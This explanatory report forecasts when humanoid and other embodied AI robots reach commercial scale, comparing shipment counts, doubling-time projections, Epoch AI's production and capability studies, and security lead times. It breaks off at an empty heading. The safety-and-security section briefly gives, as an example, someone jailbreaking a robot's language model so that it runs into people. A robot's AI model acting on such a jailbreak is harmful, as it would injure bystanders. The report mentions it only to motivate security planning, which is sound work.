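# Forecasting when embodied AI agents reach commercial scale, and planning security around the date

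## Embodied AI agents, commercial scale and security planning

An embodied AI agent is a machine with a body that uses AI to perceive its surroundings, choose actions and carry them out without step-by-step human control. Humanoid robots, robot dogs, delivery robots, drones and self-driving cars can all fit this description. The more versatile kinds are still rare, and forecasters try to predict when factories will make them and customers will use them in large numbers. The date matters to anyone who has to guard against hostile use of these machines, because the necessary rules, product changes and skilled people can take years to put in place.

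The term "embodied AI" is somewhat imprecise. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, concede that it is partly a marketing technique for setting recent products apart from older robotics. They use it for systems that combine the body of a classical robot, which has little autonomy, with the autonomy of an AI agent, which has no body.

A welding arm in a car factory has a body but usually no AI. An engineer scripts its path, and the factory keeps everything else in place so that the script works. ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore's *White Paper on Embodied AI* (2026) contrasts machines that rely on scripts and orderly surroundings with machines that adapt as conditions change.

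A typical surgical robot falls outside the definition because a surgeon at a console perceives and chooses, and the machine follows. This is teleoperation, the control of a robot by a person at a distance. Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) gives it as an example of robotics without AI. The international vocabulary standard, ISO 8373:2021, is stricter. *World Robotics 2025* (Müller, Jurkat and colleagues, 2025) explains that the standard reserves the word "robot" for mechanisms with "a degree of autonomy", so a teleoperated manipulator is only a "robotic device".

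A coding agent that edits files and runs tests chooses its own actions, but it has no motors, so it can cause physical harm only through another machine or a person.

People in the field define embodied AI agents differently. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, includes industrial robots. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's association, gives the stock of factory robots in 2025 in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. If all of them count, embodied AI agents have already reached commercial scale. Liu warns, however, that factory-robot figures are no evidence that robots run by general AI models are already common. The federation's service-robot statistics are both too narrow and too broad for forecasting embodied AI agents. Müller and colleagues leave out military robots, self-driving passenger vehicles and nearly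 all drones, but include some hand-operated devices, for instance in search, rescue and security work.

### How a current robot works

A robot needs sensors, motors, a frame, a power source and a computer fast enough to stop an arm when somebody walks in front of it. The program that turns sensor readings into motor commands is what has changed in the past few years.

When someone tells a household robot of a newer design to put a bowl in a cupboard, the instruction goes to a robot foundation model, an AI model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to control robots on particular tasks. The main type is the vision-language-action model. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write it as π(Aₜ | oₜ), the probability of a set of actions A at time t, given an observation o. The observation consists of the camera images, the instruction and the current state of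 the robot's joints. The output is usually a "chunk", a run of several future actions. The motors carry out the chunk, the sensors take new readings, and the model computes the next chunk. GR00T N1, NVIDIA's model for humanoid robots, computes 16 actions at a time in about 64 milliseconds.

Such a model normally starts as a vision-language model trained on pictures and text from the internet, which supply its information about objects such as bowls and cupboards. Developers then train it on recordings of robots at work, often with a person steering. Physical Intelligence used about 10,000 hours of such recordings to train its model π0. Further training adapts the model to one robot or one job.

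Speed is a problem because large models produce an output only a few times a second, while smooth movement takes tens of commands a second. A simple robot would freeze at the end of each chunk of commands while it waited for the next. Developers can avoid this by computing the next chunk while the current one runs, or by splitting the work among layers that run at different speeds. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a humanoid with three such layers. The slow top layer interprets the scene and the request and sets goals, such as walking to the dishwasher and opening it. The middle layer uses the cameras, fingertip touch sensors and joint readings to set a target for every joint 200 times a second. The bottom layer handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second, and the company trained it in simulation on more than 1,000 hours of human movement. Figure's video shows the robot successfully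 unloading and reloading a dishwasher without human help, in a four-minute sequence of 61 actions, but the company gives no failure rate.

The computing that controls a robot can run outside it. Of the main models that Kadam and Parsa compare, all those with named hardware ran on desktop or data-centre graphics processors or on cloud chips. A robot's own small embedded computer appeared only as one part of a split system. Google's first Gemini Robotics model was split this way, with the heavy part in the cloud and a decoder on the robot, and had an end-to-end delay of about a quarter of a second. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* now includes a lighter version that runs on the robot. Where the model runs affects security as well as speed, because a robot that needs a distant server to act has a network connection that somebody must protect.

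The maker still has a role after the sale. Liu argues that once several robots share a platform, an improvement to the model can spread through software updates faster than institutions can adjust, although most of these systems are still research projects, pilots or early products. A customer's robot may have different abilities a year after delivery. The same update channel can deliver a security fix or a bad update.

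Some makers also have people operate their robots remotely. NEO, a home humanoid from 1X, has an "Expert Mode" that lets customers book a session in which a person wearing a virtual-reality headset steers the robot through chores it cannot do on its own, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. The sessions also provide training data. Early buyers must agree that company staff may see through the robot's cameras, according to Particle.news' *1X Opens Preorders for NEO, a Consumer Humanoid Home Robot*.

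### What counts as commercial scale

Nobody can check a claim that humanoids will "reach commercial scale by 2030". It might refer to units made, to revenue, to robots that earn their keep, or to robots that an ordinary person meets in the street, and many years could separate these. Forecasts become comparable only when they name an event. Three events cover most of what a security planner wants to know:

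- The production threshold is the date when manufacturers make one million general-purpose robots in a year.
- The useful-work threshold is the date when one million general-purpose robots do paid work with little human supervision.
- The exposure threshold is the date when enough robots are in a given kind of place for an attack on them to cause a given level of harm.

A general-purpose robot is one meant to do many kinds of physical tasks, whether or not it is shaped like a person. The threshold of one million is a convention, and a different round number would change the dates but not the method.

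The world can cross the useful-work threshold before the production threshold, because production is counted per year and useful work is counted across all the robots in service. In an invented example, manufacturers make 300,000 general-purpose robots in one year, 500,000 in the next and 800,000 in the year after. By then 1.6 million exist, although no single year's output has reached a million. If two-thirds of them do paid work with little supervision, the world has crossed the useful-work threshold first. If only a tenth do, 160,000 robots are working, and that threshold may come years after the production threshold.

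Security exposure will become serious at different dates in different places. A hospital that depends on a few dozen robots to carry medicine could be in trouble if an attacker halted them all on the same morning, whereas halting a few dozen robots spread across a country's warehouses would hardly matter. The number of robots that creates a serious risk depends on the kind of place and the level of harm considered, and some places will reach that number long before global production is large.

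Robot vacuums are a good test of these definitions. IDC's *Global Home Cleaning Robot Market 2025* (2026) counts 32.72 million home cleaning robots shipped in 2025, of which nearly three-quarters, or roughly 24 million, were vacuums. Many of today's models use AI to navigate, so they qualify as modest embodied AI agents, and they do a real job with hardly any supervision. The production and useful-work counts exclude them because they only clean floors. A forecaster who drops "general-purpose" from the definition will conclude that the event has already happened. LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), a press release from the robotics federation, reports almost 34.2 million consumer robots sold in 2025 against about 7,000 full-size humanoids, a ratio of nearly 5,000 to one.

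An attacker who wants to spy on households doesn't need a robot that can fold laundry. Narrow ability limits what a hijacked robot can do physically, but not what its sensors can record. If enough robot vacuums carry cameras and connect to the internet, they may already have passed the exposure threshold for spying.

Humanoids bought for research or for shows belong in some counts but not others. A laboratory's humanoid belongs in the production count if its maker meant it for many kinds of task, because a factory had to build it and the capacity to build more now exists. It does not belong in the useful-work count, because the laboratory is studying the robot, not employing it. A humanoid dancing at a trade fair may not even qualify as an embodied AI agent. Figure, which has a product to sell, notes that most such performances replay motions planned beforehand, much as a welding arm does.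 The buyer's purpose is irrelevant to exposure, because a crowd is near a heavy machine whether or not the machine earns money. The federation's figure of 7,000 covers only robots taller than 140 centimetres that are intended for commercial and professional use beyond research and entertainment, so it is not a count of all humanoids made.

Robots that rely on a remote worker for difficult tasks are the hardest to classify. NEO counts towards production once 1X delivers it. Whether it would also count as useful work depends on the phrase "little human supervision", which needs a number before anyone can forecast it. One suitable measure is the share of working hours in which a person is steering or watching the robot. A remote worker who helps twenty robots for a few minutes each day supplies little supervision, while one who steers a single robot all day is doing the job remotely. Companies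 seldom make this easy to measure. Ahead of a delivery planned for the end of 2026, 1X had not specified which functions would be autonomous, according to OODA Loop's *1X NEO household robot set to launch by the end of 2026*. The problem is not limited to 1X, since the federation's release notes that current humanoid applications often need human teleoperation. A remotely steered robot still counts in full towards exposure, and the operator's account and connection must be defended too.

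### Security, safety and the value of a date

Safety deals with accidental harm, while security deals with harm caused by an adversary. Perlo and colleagues divide the physical risks of embodied AI in the same way. In an accidental case, a humanoid puts a full glass of milk on a tilted table because it fails to predict what will happen. In a malicious case, someone jailbreaks a robot's language model and makes the robot run into people.

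An accident and an attack may cause the same injury, but a planner needs different evidence for each. Hours of ordinary operation make an accident rate easier to estimate, and engineers can design against the most common causes. An adversary picks the time and place and changes tactics when a defence works, so a clean record is weak evidence of security. Safety and security also sometimes conflict. A remote stop button improves safety, but an attacker could use it to halt every robot in a building.

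A security framework is a written plan for dealing with adversaries. It identifies the people and things to protect, the attackers to expect, and the measures to take. For each measure, it specifies who must carry it out, who pays, how to test that it works, and what to do when it fails. Measures range from changes inside the product to laws. Perlo and colleagues recommend mandatory testing and certification, and clearer rules on liability. Assigning responsibility for each measure can be difficult because, as Liu points out, control over a robot's abilities may rest with a model or cloud provider, far from the site where the consequences fall. For example, a hospital that can lock the room where its robots charge probably cannot inspect their next model update.

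A framework also needs a timetable, which can be based on the forecast. Security lead time is the time from the decision to adopt a measure until it protects robots in use. The latest safe time to start is the exposure date minus this lead time.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a planner at the end of 2026 expects hospitals to reach the exposure threshold sometime between 2030 and 2036, and that the protection they need takes five years to put in place. If work starts now, the protection will be ready at the end of 2031, which is too late for the earliest dates in the range but comfortably early for the later ones. If the planner waits until robots are visibly everywhere, say in 2033, hospitals will go without it until 2038. The planner has to commit before knowing the date, because work must start in 2028 for the protection to be ready by 2033, and in 2028 every date in the range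 is still possible.

Five years is a plausible figure for anything that involves law. The European Union's 2023 Machinery Regulation generally applies only from 20 January 2027. Liu connects such delays with the older Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to shape while its effects are still unknown, and hard to control once they are clear and the technology is embedded.

A trigger is an observable event, chosen in advance, that starts a planned security measure. One example is a certain number of robots working in hospitals. Triggers avoid starting every measure at once, which would mean spending money early on measures that may suit machines nobody ends up building. A trigger has to come far enough before the exposure threshold to allow for the measure's lead time.

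The work therefore follows a set order. The forecaster first defines "commercial scale" as a specific event, because a date for it is not useful otherwise. The forecaster then counts the existing robots and projects production from that count. Production figures don't show whether the robots are useful, so the forecaster assesses their ability to do paid work separately. It is best to consult other people's forecasts only at this point, when the forecaster can tell which event each one describes and combine those that describe the same event. The planner then lists the security risks, identifies those that depend on how many robots are in use, and measures the lead time of each protection against them. The planner then has a sound basis for choosing which measures to begin immediately and which to tie to a trigger.

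## Counting today's robots and projecting production

Five organisations have published totals for humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026, and the highest is more than twice the lowest. Smart Analytics Global, a market-research firm, estimates 19,100 worldwide, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026). Counterpoint Research (2026) puts the total at more than 22,000, and IDC puts it at nearly 25,000. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, breaks down IDC's figure by maker and buyer. Two Chinese industry bodies give higher totals for China alone. The Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance claims more than 30,000, according to ChinaTechNews (2026). Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, report more than 40,000, citing a national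 committee for humanoid robotics known as the Committee of 100.

The three research firms give fairly close figures for AgiBot, the largest maker. They differ most on the smaller makers, whose row is each firm's total minus AgiBot and Unitree.

| Maker | Smart Analytics Global | Counterpoint Research | IDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | 8,400 | 9,700 | 8,600 |
| Unitree | 5,900 | over 7,000 | 5,000 |
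| All others | about 4,800 | over 5,000 | about 11,000 |
| Total | 19,100 | over 22,000 | nearly 25,000 |

IDC has the lowest figure for Unitree but the highest total, because it counts about twice as many robots from smaller makers as the other two firms do. China has more than 140 humanoid manufacturers, according to Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026), so a survey of the well-known ones will miss some robots. The industry bodies may have surveyed more of the lesser-known ones.

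If the research firms did miss thousands of robots, few of them were AgiBot's. The company had built a total of 20,000 humanoids by September 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). The research firms already account for most of those, with about 5,000 shipped in 2025, between 8,400 and 9,700 in the first half of 2026, and about 4,600 in the third quarter. ПРАЙМ's *Поставки гуманоидных роботов в мире в третьем квартале превысили 16 тысяч* (2026), in Russian, reports the third-quarter figure from Counterpoint's newest count.

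Small home robots might account for the gap. UBTECH, another Chinese maker, had taken 13,361 orders for the U1, a model from its home brand, by the end of June, according to *上半年中国人形机器人出货量已超过4万台，广东贡献量如何？* (杭, 2026). If the Committee of 100 counted such orders as shipments, they would cover most of its difference with IDC. This is a guess, because neither industry body breaks its figure down by maker. The research firms do, so an outsider can compare their totals with what the companies report, which makes those totals a better starting point for a forecast.

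### What each count includes

Much of the disagreement among robot counts for 2025 comes from which sizes they include. The robotics federation's figure of about 7,000 leaves out small models. Omdia, a research firm, counts more than 13,000 robots of all sizes, according to Fortune (2026), and IDC counts about 18,000. IDC includes semi-human designs as well as human-like ones (Tarre, 2026, *Chinese vendors dominate humanoid robot market in 2025*). Only about 1,300 of the 5,200 robots that IDC credits to AgiBot for that year were full-size, according to CGTN (2026).

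UBTECH sold 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025 and ranks itself first in the world on that basis. It counts only robots taller than 160 centimetres and excludes toys and remote-controlled machines, according to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size* (2026). AgiBot sold more under IDC's classification, so the ranking depends on the definition used.

Some of these humanoids have wheels instead of legs, but they still count towards the production threshold. AgiBot's range includes full-size, half-size and wheeled models, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AgiBot gains lead in world humanoid robot uptrend* (2026), and Galbot sells a two-armed robot on wheels for heavy loads. Small companion robots for children usually do not count, although makers have begun shipping them to Chinese households, according to IDC, as reported in 凤凰网's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台*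 (2026).

The mix of large and small robots also seems to change from one half-year to the next. In IDC's data, the average price was around $37,000 in the first half of 2025 and just under $30,000 in the first half of 2026. IDC's revenue and shipment totals for all of 2025 work out to about $24,000 per robot, which implies an average near $20,000 in the second half. Makers probably shipped a lot of small, cheap robots in late 2025, since prices of individual models are unlikely to have fallen by almost half and then risen by half.

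Robot counts also differ in whether they measure orders, installations, shipments or sales. IDC put cumulative orders at more than 35,000 by the end of 2025, about twice that year's deliveries. The 2025 figure in Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* is for installations, while the firm's 2026 figures are for shipments. Morgan Stanley counts only sales to outside customers, according to Global Times' *Morgan Stanley doubles China humanoid robot shipment forecast again* (2026), so its figures exclude prototypes, trials and robots that a maker keeps for its own use.

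A company's shipments, production capacity and orders can differ widely. Leju Robotics shipped 650 humanoids in the first half of 2026. By August it had a production line with a capacity of 10,000 a year, and on August 20 it signed an order for more than 10,000. A journalist could report any of these numbers as a sign of the company's scale.

### Chinese makers and Chinese buyers

Estimates of China's share of the humanoid robot market run from about 78% to 97%, mostly because some count robots made by Chinese firms and others count robots bought by Chinese customers. In IDC's data for the first half of 2026, Chinese firms made 95% of the robots and Chinese customers bought about 78%. Smart Analytics Global reports more than 97% for makers and more than 85% for buyers. News reports often confuse the two measures. For example, TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments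 in H1* (2026) presents IDC's figure for purchases as the share that China shipped. Xinhua gives both "eight out of every ten" and 97% in neighbouring paragraphs, but the lower share appears with an annual volume of 14,400, so it probably describes 2025.

The Committee of 100 also puts China's share at 97%, which implies that the rest of the world made only about 1,200 humanoids in six months. IDC's 5% for the rest of the world comes to about the same number. So the dispute over the world total is almost entirely about Chinese production, and better data from American or European makers would do little to resolve it. Omdia's figures for 2025 are consistent with this, with Figure AI and Tesla each shipping a few hundred robots or fewer.

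A security planner needs the makers' share to know which firms control the designs and software updates, and the buyers' share to know where the robots are. By IDC's figures, customers outside China received over 5,000 humanoids in the half-year, and at least 4,000 of them must have come from Chinese firms. This pattern could change in the United States, where recent rules generally keep new models of foreign-made advanced robots off the market but don't affect models that were already authorised.

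### What the buyers do with the robots

Most humanoids still go to laboratories, classrooms, stages and data-collection centres, where they produce recordings for training AI models. IDC estimates that research and education, performances and government data-collection centres took 69% of shipments in the first half of 2026, down from 83.8% in 2025. Counterpoint Research puts the share for a similar group at a little over 60%, with 19% of shipments going to service and guidance, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics. That makes roughly 4,000 robots for factories and warehouses in six months, though shipment figures don't show what the robots do there.

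Smart Analytics Global's breakdown is very different, with industrial and commercial uses making up more than 70% of shipments, probably because its "commercial" category is broad. AgiBot's X2, for example, is popular in China's entertainment rental market, and the companies that rent it out are commercial customers. Counterpoint's narrower categories are safer for estimating how many robots do useful work.

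Public money supports some of this demand. IDC attributes part of China's growth to local governments, industrial parks and state-owned firms, which have set up test sites and bought robots (胡, 2026, *机构称中国机器人全球出货量占比超七成，上半年智元出货量超宇树*). These buyers can sustain production for several years even if the robots don't earn back their cost. They can also stop buying when a budget or policy changes. Smart Analytics Global expects pressure for mergers from 2027, especially among makers that expanded before demand was proven.

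### Projecting from a doubling time

The simplest projection assumes that production keeps multiplying by the same factor in equal periods. It then follows the formula

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/d)

Here N₀ is production in the starting year, t is the time since then, and d is production's doubling time. The time production takes to reach a target is t = d × log₂(target / N₀), where the logarithm is the number of doublings required.

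If the starting point is 16,000 humanoids in 2025, reaching the production threshold of one million a year requires a 62.5-fold increase, or just under six doublings. The date then depends on how long each doubling takes.

| Doubling time | Time for six doublings | First year with a million |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 years | 2028 |
| 9 months | 4.5 years | 2030 |
| 12 months | 6 years | 2031 |
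| 24 months | 12 years | 2037 |

The forecast date depends much less on the disputed 2025 count than on the doubling time. If the true count was 32,000, the world would need five doublings instead of six, and the date would come forward by one doubling time, which is six months in the top row and two years in the bottom one. A fourfold error in the doubling time would move the date by nine years. Forecasters should therefore spend most of their time on estimating the growth rate.

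Two counts from the same source are enough to estimate a doubling time, which is the time between them divided by log₂ of their ratio. Smart Analytics Global's count rose from roughly 5,100 in the first half of 2025, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026), to 19,100 a year later. That is a factor of 3.7 and a doubling time of 6.3 months. Counterpoint's growth of nearly 300% gives about 6 months, and IDC's 432% gives 5. The firms agree better on growth than on totals because a firm that misses the same share of robots every year still gets the right ratio. Comparing the Committee of 100's 40,000 with another source's figure for 2025 would show very high growth, partly because the definitions differ.

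None of this shows that the pace will last. A few busy factories and some enthusiastic buyers are enough to get from 5,000 robots to 19,000, but getting from 500,000 to two million requires far more parts, buildings and workers, as well as customers with work for the robots to do.

### Epoch AI's production study

Denain and Rivière (2026) examine how fast factories could increase robot production if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. Their study for the research organisation Epoch AI, *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, starts with current production of five kinds of robot.

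| Kind of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (robot dogs) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuums | 33 million | 42 months |

They distrust the humanoid trend because the numbers are tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. They put more weight on quadrupeds, which have customers in inspection, security and surveillance. Chinese makers, led by Unitree with about 40% of the quadruped market, have undercut the prices of the American firm Boston Dynamics by more than 90%, and a basic model now costs about $1,600. Robotic arms are an example of a mature market, where growth is slow but can speed up again, as it did when Chinese manufacturing expanded in the 2010s.

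If all the trends continued unchanged, the totals for 2031 would be about 75 million humanoids, 24 million quadrupeds, 312 million drones and 593 million wheeled robots. These totals appear to include every robot ever built, since the same doubling times imply that only about 110 million wheeled robots would be made that year. Denain and Rivière call the humanoid figure much more speculative than the others.

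To judge how a surge in demand would change the pace, they use a reference class (past cases similar enough to serve as a guide) made up mainly of wars. For each case, they compare the yearly growth factor of production before and after the shock. The last column here shows the ratio of the two factors.

| Case | Yearly factor before | Yearly factor after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
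| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| First-person-view drones, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The most comparable cases give an estimated speed-up of 1.4 to 2.2 times. Quadrupeds would then double every 5 to 8 months, and arms, drones and wheeled robots every 10 to 16 months.

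The humanoid projection assumes that the surge comes at the end of 2027, when production has reached about 200,000 a year and its doubling time has lengthened to about nine months. At that doubling time, production grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, which the surge raises to between 3.5 and 5.5. Three years of that growth gives roughly 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. The same method gives 15 to 60 million quadrupeds.

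Robot production could grow faster or slower than the comparison with war suggests. A robot that replaces much manual labour would be worth far more than any product in the table, so manufacturers would have more money and stronger reasons to remove obstacles. But wartime governments could order car plants to make tanks. Even with that authority and massive public funding, the United States needed four years to build a synthetic-rubber industry from almost nothing.

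### Factories and parts

Factories have to be built before robots can be mass-produced. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production of cars in 8 months. Denain and Rivière think 6 to 9 months is realistic for a robot factory in China if money is not a constraint, compared with the usual 10 to 12 months there. New plants in most Western countries take two years or more, but converting an existing car plant in the United States can take 6 to 10 months. Ford's conversion of its Louisville plant to electric vehicles took 8 to 10 months.

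The factory space needed to make ten million humanoids a year looks manageable. Agility Robotics aims to make 10,000 a year in a 70,000-square-foot factory, and Denain and Rivière assume 6,000 to be cautious. At that output per square foot, ten million a year would need about 110 million square feet, or some 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building the plants would take about 40,000 workers and running them between 40,000 and 120,000, which a single large industry can recruit.

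The supply of parts is a tighter limit. Denain and Rivière compared the world's output of each component with the number one robot needs. Cameras, batteries, bearings and wiring are plentiful. The output of torque sensors and high-resolution encoders, which measure a joint's exact position, is enough for about 1.25 million humanoids a year, and the output of servo motors is enough for about 4.5 million.

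Precision reducers would run short first. These gearboxes sit between a motor and a joint and trade speed for turning force, so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. The humanoid in the study needs six planetary reducers, for load-bearing joints such as the thighs, and four cycloidal reducers, which are common in elbows. The world makes about three million planetary and two million cycloidal reducers each year. Each supply is enough for at most about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly 30 times the number made in 2025.

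That figure is generous because it assumes every one of these reducers goes into a humanoid. More elaborate hands would lower it. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if other makers copied that design, each robot could need three or more times as many reducers. But many early jobs in warehouses and light manufacturing may not need such hands, and better software has often made up for simple grippers.

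Reducer suppliers can expand production because the parts need tolerances of micrometres rather than nanometres and can be made without clean rooms. Chinese firms are already investing heavily in making them. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 under existing plans. If demand surges, they think it could grow 10 to 30 times by 2030.

This makes 2028, the earliest date in the extrapolation, look doubtful. Doubled output would support exactly one million humanoids a year if nobody else bought a reducer. But robot dogs also use planetary reducers, about four each by the study's figures. If robot dog production stayed on trend, it would approach one million in 2028 and use nearly four million of the six million planetary reducers available, leaving enough for about 350,000 humanoids. To support a million humanoids that year, suppliers would soon have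 to start expanding well beyond their present plans.

### Why the two ranges for 2030 differ

Denain and Rivière's final ranges combine the factory and component limits. They cover annual production rates at the end of 2030, again on the assumption that demand surges at the end of 2027.

| Kind of robot | Clearly achievable | Plausible or ambitious | Needs unusual luck or looks hard |
|---|---|---|---|
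| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | above 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | around 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

For humanoids, this is well below the 10 to 30 million that the wartime cases suggest. Much of the difference arises because the wartime calculation applies the faster growth from the first day of the surge, while manufacturers would spend most of 2028 building factories, leaving only about two years of full-speed growth. If production grew at its old pace in 2028 and at the wartime pace for the next two years, it would reach about 6 to 15 million. Reducers account for most of the remaining difference, since a 10- to 30-fold expansion would support 5 to 15 million humanoids. Drones lose less time because small workshops can assemble them, as Ukraine's did.

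The study leaves out robots that build robots. Capable humanoids could help construct factories, make components and generate training data, all of which would shorten the later stages of the expansion. Denain and Rivière expect this effect only after the first few waves of production, so it should matter more for the 2030s than for the first million robots. They also assume that ordinary engineers and managers, not a superintelligent AI, run the expansion. Both choices make the ranges conservative if AI transforms industry quickly.

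The surge is itself an assumption, and it shifts the projection in the opposite direction. The study gives no probability that robots will become useful enough to cause a surge by the end of 2027. Even without one, it estimates that existing plans to expand reducer production would support roughly 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by 2030, so if production has not reached one million a year by then, the cause will probably be a lack of customers.

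### The 2026 counts against the trend

If production doubles every six months, yearly production quadruples, so it should rise from 16,000 humanoids in 2025 to 64,000 in 2026. ПРАЙМ reports Counterpoint figures of over 16,000 for the third quarter and over 38,000 for the first nine months. Makers would have to ship about 26,000 in the last quarter to stay on the trend. If they only match the third quarter, the year will end near 54,000, a doubling time of about seven months. Smart Analytics Global expects close to 60,000 for the year. In August, Counterpoint forecast more than 50,000.

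Growth within the year looks slower still. Shipments averaged about 11,000 a quarter in the first half and rose to 16,000 in the third quarter, a pace at which they would double in about eight months. One quarter is weak evidence, especially if makers rush deliveries at the end of the year, but the pace fits Denain and Rivière's assumption that the doubling time will lengthen to about nine months by the end of 2027. Growth at that rate from 54,000 in 2026 would bring production to a little over 200,000 a year at the end of 2027, almost exactly the level at which their surge begins.

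Restarting the extrapolation from 54,000 in 2026 changes the dates only modestly. With a doubling time of six months, production in 2028 falls just short of a million, so the date moves to 2029. With doubling times of nine and twelve months, the dates stay at 2030 and 2031. With 24 months, the date moves from 2037 to 2035 because the new starting count already includes a year of much faster growth.

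## Judging when robots can do enough paid work

Under existing plans, factories may have enough parts to build a million or more humanoids a year by 2030, but customers will keep buying the robots only if they can do a job. Most public evidence of whether they can comes from videos the makers chose to release. A video shows that a robot did something at least once. An employer also needs to know how often it fails, how fast it works, whether it copes with unfamiliar objects, how long it can run in uncut video, and how much help people give it.

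### Reading a demonstration

Small differences in reliability, the share of attempts that succeed, matter a great deal in use. As an invented example, suppose a robot performs 1,000 actions in an eight-hour shift, and somebody has to step in for five minutes after every failure.

| Reliability | Interventions per shift | Average gap between them | Robots one helper can serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | about 10 minutes | 2 |
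| 99% | 10 | 48 minutes | about 10 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 8 hours | about 96 |

Longer chores require higher reliability at each step. If a chore has 20 steps and every step must succeed, a robot that is 95% reliable at each step finishes it 36% of the time. At 99% per step, the robot finishes 82% of the time, and at 99.9% it finishes 98% of the time.

A robot can sometimes fail at a task and keep working without human help. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) describes a 24-hour run in which a DYNA Robotics robot folded more than 850 napkins with a 99.4% success rate and no human intervention. It folded about five napkins badly and moved on to the next one each time. A robot that drops a glass on a kitchen floor can't do that, so a buyer should ask for the intervention rate as well as the success rate.

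Transfer is a robot's ability to handle objects, places or tasks it wasn't trained on. Makers rarely demonstrate it, and Rivière and Denain advise against assuming it without an explicit test. A Physical Intelligence robot unlocked a door with a key, but it lined up the key without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that the company had trained it on that same lock.

Cuts in a film can hide failed attempts, so one unedited hour is better evidence than a dozen clips. People can also do part of the task for the robot. In demonstrations of the cooking robot Zippy, someone had already peeled and cut the ingredients, and when a Berkeley robot assembled a simple IKEA shelf, a person put in all the screws.

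Outside tests avoid some of these problems, but they are expensive, because someone has to buy the hardware and put everything back after each trial. Competitors can also game them. On RoboArena, where volunteers compare pairs of robot control programs, some teams signed up as evaluators and then often left their assigned evaluations unfinished, according to *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*

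### Epoch AI's assessment of February 2026

Rivière and Denain, who also wrote Epoch AI's production study, graded 14 tasks on a five-level scale. For each task, they looked for the best autonomous robot of any shape, excluding machines that follow a script or a remote operator. They drew on demonstrations, research papers, commercial use and interviews with roboticists to assess reliability, speed, cost and transfer.

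| Grade | Meaning | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown individual skills under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash |
| Validated in lab | Robots have shown most of the skills in controlled settings, with reasonable reliability | Sorting packages, folding laundry, tidying a bedroom |
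| Pilot deployment | Robots do the task for real, in a limited area or role | Carrying a person through a building, delivering food |
| Production deployment | Companies use the robots commercially, with proven economic value | Picking and placing varied items, manoeuvring underwater |

Warehouse picking had the best results of any task that involves handling objects. Amazon's Vulcan arm picks and stows items ranging from books to bags of sweets at close to human speed, and it calls a person when it gets stuck. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than people do. Based on their interviews, Rivière and Denain estimate that reliability in such warehouses is above 99% and possibly 99.9%.

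Package sorting was less mature. In an uncut one-hour film, a Figure humanoid sorted packages with about 95% accuracy at roughly a quarter of an average worker's speed. Physical Intelligence's robots averaged about 52% on the Robot Olympics, a set of deliberately hard household tasks such as using a key, even though the company had recorded training data for those tasks.

Most of this gap comes from the surroundings. A warehouse operator can arrange the shelves and floor around the robot, while a home changes when people buy new pans or move the furniture. Variety also matters within a single skill. DYNA's robots folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% passed the quality check, but towels are all alike. Physical Intelligence reported 95% success on T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans. Navigation is more mature because a robot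 can be ten centimetres off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass.

The two machines behind the 99% figure would not count towards the useful-work threshold. Vulcan is a fixed arm in an area closed to people. Stretch only unloads boxes, and an employee has to bring it to the right spot. The best evidence for more versatile robots came from single repetitive jobs, such as DYNA's work with towels or plugging in battery connectors, which humanoids do at the Chinese manufacturer CATL. CATL claims they do this with 99% reliability at human speed.

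### New results at work and at home

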